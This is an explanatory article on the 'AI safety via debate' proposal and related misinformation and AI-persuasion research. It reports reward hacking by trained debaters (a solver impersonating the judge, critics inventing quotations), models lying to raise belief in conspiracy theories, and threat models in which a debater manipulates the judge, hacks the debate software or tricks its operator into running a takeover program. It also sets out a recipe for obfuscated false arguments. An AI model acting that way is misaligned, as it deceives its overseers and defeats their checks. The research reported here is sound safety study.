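Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training a very capable system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, since this resembles training it to deceive. They point out that other methods have the same problem, because ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a system to fool whatever scores it.

Rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, a remedy that "AI safety via debate" rejects, would make the problem worse. If Alice lied and Bob noticed, he would have a reason to keep quiet, because he would lose his own reward by exposing her. In the zero-sum game, he gains by speaking up.

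Abram Demski later argued in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* for a game that isn't zero-sum, but for a different reason. He worried that a dishonest debater could keep arguing forever. After discussion in the comments, he concluded that if this were possible, the judge could not tell honest debates from dishonest ones under any scoring system. He conceded that he had not given much of an argument for his alternative.

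A zero-sum score prevents collusion only if both debaters care about the score. In their post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers write that AI systems that are already misaligned "could easily collude in the debate to fool the judge." They expect debate to be more useful for training systems that aren't yet misaligned. Developers could then occasionally run full debates while the system is in use to catch bad behaviour.

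The same experiments show that training a model to convince a judge can produce manipulation even without an opponent. The solver, which writes the mathematical solutions, learned to add comments that seemed to come from the judge, such as "The judge is convinced." Thirty percent of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions, and later in almost all of them. Over the course of training, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

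When the researchers added a critic, the solver stopped impersonating the judge, but the critic developed its own tricks. It complained about ambiguous wording in the problems, such as whether a number had to be real, used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge.

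When the solver could reply, it became nearly as accurate with the weakened judge as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. But its replies used capital letters and accused the critic of various things, so the extra turn did not make the debate more honest.

The critic's instructions made little difference. Critics told to confirm correct solutions ended up behaving just like critics told to make the strongest case against every solution. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. Incentives could also override bad instructions. A solver told to give wrong answers did so at first, and once revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It then learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver that never received it.

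The researchers accept that the critic may lie. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who has to argue the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, people use only the solver's first answer, and the debate counts as successful if that answer is correct. This approach gives up the 2018 hope that both debaters would try to tell the truth.

Another worry is that one network plays both roles, so the network that gives people honest solutions has also practised bluffing. It is unknown whether that practice affects its behaviour elsewhere, and the researchers leave to future work whether debate training reduces deception more generally. They tried allowing draws, which might have given the critic less reason to attack correct solutions, but in early experiments this worked no better than having no critic.

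### Manipulating the judge

The tricks in these experiments were crude compared with what Irving and colleagues feared from a much stronger system, which might talk a person into doing something dangerous. They proposed keeping statements short so that Bob would have time to warn the judge.

Wei Dai pointed out that Bob would have to know about the same weakness in the judge as Alice, recognise that she was exploiting it, and convince the judge of this before the manipulation worked. Nobody knows whether Bob could do this for every kind of weakness people have.

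Irving and colleagues suggested that developers might notice successful manipulation early, for example if one agent started to win every debate in which it spoke first. Wei Dai replied that a manipulative agent might also win when it spoke second, or win only on certain subjects. If the judge were susceptible to conspiracy theories, an agent could exploit that in debates about history or current events, and debates about other subjects would look normal. Irving and colleagues also admitted that watching for such patterns wouldn't help if the first successful manipulation were enough for the system to escape human control.

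Christiano himself was not convinced that debate protects against this kind of attack. When Wei Dai asked whether the paper was more optimistic than Christiano was, Christiano said its wording was a compromise, though not far from his own view. He thought short statements help but don't solve the problem.

A debater might also attack the software that runs the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice changing the program so that both debaters win forever. Bob could warn the judge, as he could about manipulation, but he has no reason to if the attack makes him a winner too, because the debate is then no longer zero-sum.

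### Winning by replacing the judge

Michael Cohen made a related argument in 2020 in *The “AI Debate” Debate*. He argued that a debater might win by tricking the person running the debate into starting a program that takes over the world, replaces that person, and declares the debater the winner. He considered this a more serious problem than whether people are good judges, because developers can change the rules and try again if judges make mistakes, but nobody would be left to fix the mistake after a takeover.

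Cohen thought the danger depended on how far ahead the system plans. He was fairly sure a chatbot would never produce a dangerous argument if it printed one word at a time, read the person's typed reply, and optimized only for that reply, but it would also be useless. If it optimizes for what the person types over a long exchange, it can do useful work, but it can also gain by taking control of the keyboard.

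He didn't think a second debater would help much. He compared the debaters to two equally good basketball players who throw at the same hoop from opposite sides, each trying to score first. Their balls sometimes collide above the hoop and bounce away, but if both keep throwing, one of them will probably score. In his analogy, a basket means that an AI system has taken over the world.

Cohen considered starting with very short debates and lengthening them until they were just useful enough. But debates on some subjects may become dangerous at much shorter lengths than others. He thought a debate about how to stop other people from building dangerous AI could be especially risky.

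He preferred to seal the judge in a room and end the debate as soon as the judge leaves. The judge can't start the dangerous program from inside, and the result is final by the time the judge is outside. A debater whose only goal is to win this debate therefore gains nothing by persuading the judge to leave and run the program. The room doesn't protect against a system that also has goals beyond the debate, because the judge could still leave believing something harmful.

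Christiano replied that safety alone isn't enough, because people need honest answers from AI systems about as capable as any malicious system to help them keep the malicious one under control. He also thought that if an AI system in a laboratory could easily kill its operators to win a debate, someone else's system would probably already have killed them for their money.

Cohen and Christiano disagreed about how fast other developers would catch up with the leading AI projects. Cohen expected the top one or two projects to be months ahead, perhaps more than a year, which would give them time to use a safe system even if rivals might later build more capable ones. Christiano thought that many people would have very valuable AI systems long before anyone had one that could overpower humans. Cohen became less confident after this exchange and proposed that researchers plan separately for each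 possibility.

In Google DeepMind's experiments, the judge is a model that only gives a verdict, so a debater cannot persuade a person to run a program during training. People still act on the solver's answers after training. The researchers expect people to design the rules and check the results while models judge, because a single task can now involve millions of words or word fragments, too many for a person to read.

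## False arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Alice can sometimes win with a lie without manipulating the judge, by making a long argument with one false step. If Bob can't find that step, he may lose even if he knows that her conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found this problem while testing debate with people, and it is the most direct challenge to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

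### Debating physics puzzles

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions. The debaters were members of their team and paid contractors who knew physics. One argued for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. The judges were paid online workers. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This kept out careless readers and people who could have solved the physics questions themselves.

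At first, the debaters wrote whatever they liked. When the honest debater pointed to a flaw, the liar could pretend the criticism was about something else or claim that the real flaw was in the honest argument. A judge who didn't know physics couldn't tell which complaint to pursue.

The researchers therefore divided the debates into rounds of smaller questions and answers. One disputed question became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes explained why a debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next question. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times to reach it and recover them by winning. A liar who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

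Cross-examination dealt with debaters who changed the meaning of a word during a debate. In a puzzle about melting icebergs, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice alone and sometimes the ice with the air bubble inside it. Cross-examination relies on questioning an earlier copy of the debater. Since a person can't be copied, the researchers proposed that a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answer instead.

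These rules made it harder to be vague or evasive, but liars could still win with clear, specific arguments. They could often build one with a fatal mistake that the honest debater couldn't locate. Being able to choose the next question didn't help, because the honest debater didn't know which question would expose the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano say they could build a false argument whose flaw nobody could locate for every physics question they were studying. Barnes told Filan that they had written a number of these arguments and judged them by eye, but "haven't robustly experimentally shown" the claim. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, she said they hadn't tested this systematically.

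### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano call false arguments of this kind obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, and the argument is invalid because a few of its steps are flawed. Neither debater knows which steps those are, and the argument is too large for a random search to find them. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

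Their recipe is roughly this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Check that the claim is strong enough to support your answer, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Defend each of those two statements in the same way, and keep going.

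The problem can also be stated in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to prove a false statement F. She picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, her first claim is false. If A is true, her second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. One of her two claims must be false, but she doesn't know which.

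To defend these claims, she picks two more statements, B and C, which also have a 50% chance of being true. She now makes four claims:

| Alice's claim | When it is false | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false and B is true | 25% |
| If B implies A, then A | A and B are both false | 25% |
| C implies that A implies F | A and C are both true | 25% |
| If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F | A is true and C is false | 25% |

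Suppose Alice splits a false claim in two, then splits each of those in two, and exactly one of the four resulting claims is false. If she continues this way for ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, so a claim the judge checks at random is 99.9% likely to be true.

Alice doesn't know where her own mistake is, so letting Bob see her activations wouldn't help him find it. This differs from the earlier bridge simulation example, where Alice had seen the true result and hidden it.

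### A number with no factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published its factors.

Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob can show that it does without finding one. For example, if an odd number n is prime, dividing 2^n by n always leaves a remainder of 2. Dividing 2^7 (128) by 7 leaves 2. Dividing 2^9 (512) by 9 leaves 8, which shows that 9 isn't prime without finding its factor 3. Bob runs a more refined test of this kind on RSA-2048 and gives a proof that the test works.

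Alice picks a number X, claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and concludes that it has no prime factors. She chooses X so that the two ranges seem equally likely to contain one.

As stated, the example has a small gap. RSA-2048 has one factor below its square root and one above, so wherever Alice puts X, Bob can name a claim that must be false. She can close the gap by covering only the numbers from 2 up to the square root, because if none of those divides RSA-2048, it's prime. Exactly one of her two claims is then false, and Bob doesn't know which. To lead the judge to the factor, he would have to guess the correct half about 1,000 times in a row.

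Bob can say that his test proves a factor exists, so one of Alice's claims must be wrong. But Alice can reply that his proof must contain a mistake, and that she doesn't know where either.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice. Bob might convince the judge that finding a mistake in his short proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that his proof is sound, while his failure to find a factor would show nothing. The judge could also refuse to accept arguments that look like hers. Barnes and Christiano think more realistic obfuscated arguments would be harder to recognise, and point out that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

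### Why a long honest argument looks the same

Honest debaters often need long arguments too. A physicist may solve a puzzle in a minute using a shortcut learned from years of practice, but to convince a judge without that practice, the physicist has to justify the shortcut or explain the solution without it.

Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments about their puzzles, and each already had around 30 questions. Where the two sides disagreed about the smallest questions, the largest gap was between about 100% and 96% confidence. If each of 30 steps had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, there would be a 71% chance of at least one mistake. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a step, which they think is probably too much to ask.

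The judge therefore sees nearly the same debate whether the argument is honest or obfuscated. One debater says the argument probably contains no mistake, and the other says it probably does but can't point to one. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, as is almost every step in the obfuscated one.

A reader suggested that Bob could start a debate about whether Alice's argument was deliberately confusing. Barnes considered this the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend in a debate. She told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look "a bit fishy" to her because energy arguments are usually simpler. She said she'd have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics, which is the position the judge is in.

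### What this does to the 2018 theorem

The theorem by Irving and colleagues that optimal debate can settle any question in PSPACE assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Such a debater could factor RSA-2048 and would find the flaw in any obfuscated argument. Nobody expected real systems to have that much power, but Barnes and Christiano say they had hoped that a trained system's shortcuts would let it find its way through arguments far too large to write out. People had known for several years that perfect play might take too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often create such situations on purpose, in ordinary language.

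They now call their earlier hope "overly optimistic". They think that if the debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA. A conclusion is in MA if it has a complete proof of manageable length that a checker, who may use random choices, can verify in a manageable time.

In practice, this means trusting an argument only if random checks would be likely to expose a false one. The argument could be short, or it could be robust, meaning its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong. For example, if a single wrong step could ruin a 500-step argument, ten random checks would have a 2% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, ten checks would have about an 89% chance of finding one of them.

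Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough. A system may also know something because a rule of thumb worked on its training examples. In theory, it could claim that the rule worked on the first half of the examples and on the second half, and let its opponent dispute either claim. Barnes told Filan that this is unrealistic because neither debater will remember how well the rule did on each part of the data.

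### Writing out the whole argument

One reply, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is to make Alice write out her complete reasoning in steps that a person could check. Bob then names one step he says is wrong, and a person checks it. The paper proves that the honest side needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is, so a person might read only a few sentences of a long legal contract. In this setting, lying is harder than refuting a lie. The result assumes that the honest debater can write out the whole argument, so it applies only to arguments of manageable length.

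*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by the same researchers, explains why this assumption can fail. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that people can't judge, and explaining each one takes 1,000 steps that they can, so the full argument has a million steps. Alice could write out her own 1,000 steps, let Bob pick one, and explain only that one, which takes 2,000 steps in total. But Bob has to know which step to pick, so Alice can again make the flaw hard to locate.

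The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she wrongly claims that it doesn't, he can show her the factor. A reader objected that Alice could say she doesn't know. The researchers agreed that they had no way to make the method work, because they would have to show that her ignorance about Bob's question is evidence about the original one. For some problems, it's also very hard for Bob to make up a question he already knows the answer to.

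### Saying how likely each step is to be wrong

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes another reply, a method in which Bob does not need to find the mistake. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one to debate next and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains points if she is right, and later rounds are worth more. A person judges the claim at the end.

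Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and one is false, but nobody knows which. Bob can say that one step is false and that each step is 99% likely to be true. Alice can't find an estimate that is far off, so she scores almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can, on average, hold a dishonest Alice to a low score with computing effort comparable to hers.

An honest Alice wins if she knows the answers to her smaller claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. In symbols, an argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

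P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose Alice says a drug works because most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Her conclusion holds unless at least a quarter of those supporting studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that her conclusion is wrong is at most 20%. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, and the same 5% doubt about each step puts no limit on the chance that the proof is wrong.

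The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs access to the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find the strategy some other way. The limit on Bob's computing effort also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

### Did this solve the problem?

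When the method came out in June 2025, Barnes praised its mathematics in an online discussion but said it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the title's reference to avoiding obfuscation was a bit misleading. A debate can always defeat obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might be one. The difficulty she and Christiano had described was doing this without also rejecting long honest arguments, and she didn't think the new method could handle their original examples.

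Another participant thought the result should still matter to people who had feared that obfuscation would let liars win. If the theorem applies, honest debaters instead lose some debates they should have won. That failure is much better for safety, though a method that rejects too many true answers wouldn't be useful.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when the arguments are unstable, so it rejects both. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, they keep the title but say that the method mitigates the problem. They also correct an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

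They suggest that most important questions might fall into two groups. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, but software can check them. Scientific conclusions often rest on a lot of imperfect evidence, so they may hold up even if some of it is wrong. The physics puzzles don't fit neatly into either group, because their solutions depend on every step but the debaters wrote them in ordinary language that software can't check.

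### Work in 2026

Li and colleagues designed a debate in which Alice loses if a few errors would overturn her conclusion. Bob doesn't need to know which of her smaller claims are false. He can use the structure of her argument to pick a claim at random.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion, so a majority does. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support her conclusion, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of finding one that doesn't. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, being wrong about a single one could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance might be as low as 2%. Under these rules, Alice loses if she relies on such a narrow majority, even if she is telling the truth.

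If Alice has to support each paper with another majority vote, and each vote in that one with a third, Bob must pick a false claim three times in a row to catch her. With a one-in-four chance each time, his chance of catching her in any one debate is at least 1 in 64. About 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once, whereas checking the whole argument would mean examining 99 × 99 × 99, or about 970,000, claims.

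Li and colleagues handle the same kinds of argument as the 2025 method, but their guarantee applies to each question instead of to an average over many. They also prove that if Bob and the judge can only test claims by asking for human judgments, without any knowledge of how people reach them, no debate rules can work with substantially fewer judgments for a given argument. New rules alone therefore can't make debate work for long, delicate honest arguments.

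*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate and has a single AI system prove its answer to a checker, with no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, the method needs either a computation that still gives the right result when a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong, or judgments that follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is another form of stability.

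Li and colleagues leave open whether debate could go further by using Bob's own ability to solve the problems Alice sets. An expert who can sense which part of an argument looks wrong doesn't have to search at random, and the proof of the limit doesn't account for that skill. That skill would help with the physics puzzles only if experts can usually tell where an obfuscated argument goes wrong, which nobody had tested systematically when Barnes and Christiano described the problem.

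## Misinformation research and the cost of refuting nonsense

It takes skill to build an argument whose flaw no expert can find. Most false claims are much cruder, yet people who spend their time correcting them still complain that they can't keep up. If refuting a lie usually takes more work than telling one, that weakens the 2018 proposal's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie in debate. But most of the evidence comes from television, social media and public meetings, where the rules differ from those of the proposed debate game.

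### Brandolini's law

In January 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that the energy needed to refute bullshit is "an order of magnitude bigger" (ten times bigger) than that needed to produce it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a book about errors in human judgment, just before watching a talk show with the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi.

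The economist Frédéric Bastiat made this complaint in 1845, long before it had a name. He wrote that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed long, dry explanations to show that it was incomplete.

Brandolini's law is an adage. Brandolini didn't measure anything, and the factor of ten is a figure of speech. People support the law with examples, such as that of Jeff Yates, a Radio-Canada journalist who fact-checked a popular video about COVID-19 made by a pineapple importer. Yates said the video took 15 minutes to make and three days to check, which is a factor of about 96 if he worked eight hours a day. But people remember and repeat the striking cases, and in plenty of others a false claim takes more work to make than to refute. A forger can spend months on a painting that a laboratory exposes in an afternoon by finding a pigment first made after the artist's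 death.

Yates spent his three days finding out what was true, which meant calling experts, and then writing something that people would want to read. In an AI debate, a debater can do the research privately, and only the presentation uses the judge's time.

### The Gish gallop

A speaker can exploit this imbalance by making many weak claims too quickly for anyone to answer. Eugenie Scott named this the Gish gallop in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994), after Duane Gish, who debated evolution for the Institute for Creation Research. Scott ran the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, and scientists often asked her whether to accept such debates.

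She gives the example of a creationist who says the biologist Stephen Jay Gould has admitted that the fossil record doesn't support gradual evolution. Gould was writing about how fast species change, and he didn't doubt that they do. The creationist needs only one sentence, but the scientist has to explain the difference between how fast species change and whether they change, and why a famous name settles neither question, to an audience that may know little biology. Even a scientist who answers several claims well leaves people thinking "Yeah, but" about the ones left unanswered.

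Scott objected to debates in which the creationist spoke for 45 minutes or an hour without interruption. She proposed that the debaters take one narrow topic at a time, with ten minutes for the first speaker, five for the reply and two for a final response, and then swap roles. She was also happy to appear on radio, where she could interrupt her opponent with questions. According to Scott, the Institute for Creation Research always refused the shorter format, which she took as a sign that it would work.

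Her account is one campaigner's experience, and she describes audiences who mostly came to cheer for the creationist, some of them in church buses. Still, she identifies a cause that a debate designer can control, which is the time limit. In her definition of the gallop, which NCSE quoted in 2023, the opponent has "no possibility of refuting in the time available".

### How far false news travels

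The best-known measurement of false claims spreading faster than true ones comes from Twitter. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) tracked about 126,000 chains of retweets, involving about 3 million people, between 2006 and 2017. The chains carried claims that had been investigated by fact-checking organisations, six of which agreed on at least 95% of the verdicts.

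True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The people who spread false claims had fewer followers and had used Twitter for less time, so well-connected users didn't cause the difference. After allowing for such factors, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that users were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one. Automated accounts sped up the spread of true and false claims about equally.

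Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) think novelty may partly explain why false news spread faster than true news on Twitter. They compared both with what users had seen on Twitter over the previous 60 days and found that the false claims were less similar to it. Replies to false claims also expressed more surprise and disgust. They don't claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets.

Fact-checkers' choice of which claims to investigate could distort the comparison. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore had three students check 13,240 chains that no fact-checking organisation had looked at, and the results were nearly identical. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook had found that true rumours got more shares each than false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues consider it less conclusive because it was smaller and ended before false news became so common.

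None of these figures measures belief. Someone may pass on a claim because it is alarming or funny, without having decided whether it's true.

### What a correction does to a belief

*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the standard psychology experiment on corrections, in which people read 10 to 15 statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests that carelessness caused the fire, and a later one retracts that information. When people then answer questions about the fire, many still rely on what they read first, even if they remember the correction, and even if they were warned beforehand that this might happen. Researchers call this the continued-influence effect.

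Walter and Tukachinsky pooled many experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis and found that a correction does not, on average, entirely remove the effect of the false information, according to *Debunking health myths on the internet*. The explanation with the most consistent support is that people build a simple causal story, and the correction removes a cause without replacing it, as when people learn that carelessness didn't start a fire but not what did.

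How much a false claim affected people before it was corrected also matters. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found that corrections weakened positive and negative false claims about COVID-19 by about the same amount. The negative claims had affected people's attitudes more to begin with, so some of their influence remained, but the paper doesn't conclude that corrections of negative claims work less well.

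The effect of corrections also fades. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes an experiment that scored how much each of about 600 people relied on the false information. When people answered immediately, whether they had seen a correction accounted for about 49% of the variation that the experiment's other factors didn't explain, compared with 7% when they answered after a delay. The first figure is more relevant to debate because the judge gives a verdict as soon as the debate ends.

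For some years, researchers feared that correcting a false belief could strengthen it, which they called a backfire effect. If this were common, Bob would help Alice by refuting her. In 2005, Nyhan and Reifler found the effect among American conservatives who read a correction of the claim that inspectors had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. When they repeated the experiment in 2006, the correction worked as intended. *Processing political misinformation* found no backfire in either of its two experiments, and people believed the false claims less after the explanations.

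A separate worry was that repeating a myth to correct it would make the myth more familiar, and so more believable. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration was an unpublished study of a flyer about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading it, people misremembered many of the myths as facts. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated a 2017 study that had reported a backfire. It added a measure of people's prior beliefs and used several questions for each attitude, because single questions are unreliable and may have produced some earlier backfires. The backfire did not reappear.

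### Answering a science denier in public

Two psychologists at the University of Erfurt tested corrections in something closer to a debate. In six online experiments with 1,773 people, participants heard or read an interview with a science denier. In most of the experiments, he argued that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that isn't 100% safe. For some participants, nobody answered him. For the others, an advocate of science replied in one of three ways:

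- with facts about the topic, such as the vaccine's safety record;
- by exposing the technique, pointing out that no medical product, including aspirin, is 100% safe;
- with both.

The psychologists measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another. On average, the debate left attitudes towards vaccination or climate action 0.32 worse than before. Attitudes worsened most when nobody replied. Replies that included facts improved attitudes by 0.21 compared with replies that didn't, and exposing the technique improved them by 0.31. Using both methods was not clearly better than using one.

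The experiments found no backfire effect, even among conservatives or people who distrusted vaccines. The denier influenced these groups more, and exposing his technique was especially helpful for conservatives.

This supports part of the central claim. A short reply that explains what is wrong with a lie's reasoning can undo some of its effect on people who know little about the subject. But the denier never got to answer the advocate, so the honest side could do worse in a debate with several turns. Jesse Singal, writing for the British Psychological Society, quotes the researchers' caution that such debates are "only one building block" in fighting misinformation.

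### An AI arguing for or against a conspiracy theory

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a language model lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This was an encouraging sign that truth may have an advantage in argument, but their model was arguing for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model argues for the conspiracy in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

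In four experiments, researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, usually with permission to lie, and people rated their belief again. The researchers fact-checked the theories and judged about 91% of them false.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory |
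|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

When allowed to lie, the models raised people's belief in a theory about as effectively as they lowered it. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which followed the instruction to argue for the theory in only 21.4% of conversations and usually argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points.

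The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. However, those who heard arguments for their theory said they had learned more new information and rated the arguments as stronger.

Afterwards, the researchers told everyone who had heard arguments for a theory that the model had misled them, and a second model went through the false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than it had started. A similar follow-up in the last experiment preserved the effect of arguments against a theory. This is the part of the study most like a debate, and it favours the honest side. But the experimenters had announced who was lying, which a judge in a debate has to work out, and the first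 model had no chance to defend itself.

The instruction to use only accurate claims reduced explicitly false claims in favour of conspiracies from 22.8% to 5.9%. In 14.8% of conversations under this instruction, the model did not really argue for the theory, and belief fell. Where it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of standard GPT-4o's effect. It paltered, choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues warn that fact-checkers may be unable to flag any sentence in such an argument.

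### AI against expert persuaders

The models in those experiments did not compete with anybody. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who are good at persuasion, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants typically chatted for 14 minutes about a British policy question and rated their agreement before and after. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

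The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems shifted opinions by 6.0 percentage points more than the debaters did. Most of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI, studying their earlier conversations, and seeing what the AI would have written in their place. This reduced the gap to 4.1 points.

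The AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and reply speed, its estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points.

They think the AI wins by delivering more information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and others, had earlier assigned models different instructions at random and found that instructions producing more factual claims tended to move opinions further. The 2026 experiments found the same connection. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the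 number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

People could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with people feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up", where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

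In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the fundraisers by 6.6%. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. Among people surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

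### What carries over to the debate game

Much of this evidence involves an audience that passes claims on. A debate has one judge, and a debater gains nothing if a claim spreads, so the Twitter results are weak evidence about the central claim. Arguments can also affect what people share differently from what they believe. In the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, people wrote social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory changed what they were willing to post far more than arguments for it did, although both changed private belief by similar amounts.

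Most of the contests were also unequal. Scott's scientists faced opponents who debated for a living, and the AI in the persuasion experiments could write about five times as much per message as its human rivals. In self play, both debaters can write equally quickly, so neither has that advantage. The gap between AI and human persuaders is therefore not evidence that a lying AI would beat an honest one.

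The research is relevant to the judge, a person listening to two systems that may each be more persuasive than a world-champion debater. On the conspiracy theories, models allowed to lie were about as persuasive as models arguing for the truth. This is strong evidence against the idea that the truth simply sounds better, but weaker evidence against the proposal's central claim that honesty wins, because the models had no opponent until the researchers supplied one.

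A paid judge who reads every statement should do better than someone scrolling through Twitter or cheering in a hall, but attention alone may not be enough. Participants in the persuasion experiments talked for 14 minutes and still didn't notice which partners were making things up. However, nobody had asked them to look for false claims, and policy questions rarely have a correct answer. A judge with clear instructions and an opponent who points out false claims is in a better position, but these experiments didn't test how much better.

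The Gish gallop loses most of its danger when debaters get equal turns and a single exposed flaw loses the debate. Suppose Alice uses 300 words to make 20 claims, and Brandolini's factor of ten is right, so Bob needs 150 words to refute a claim that took her 15. If Bob also has 300 words, he can refute two claims. The audience Scott described would remember the other 18. Under the 2018 rules, Bob needs to refute only one, provided the refutation fits within his word limit.

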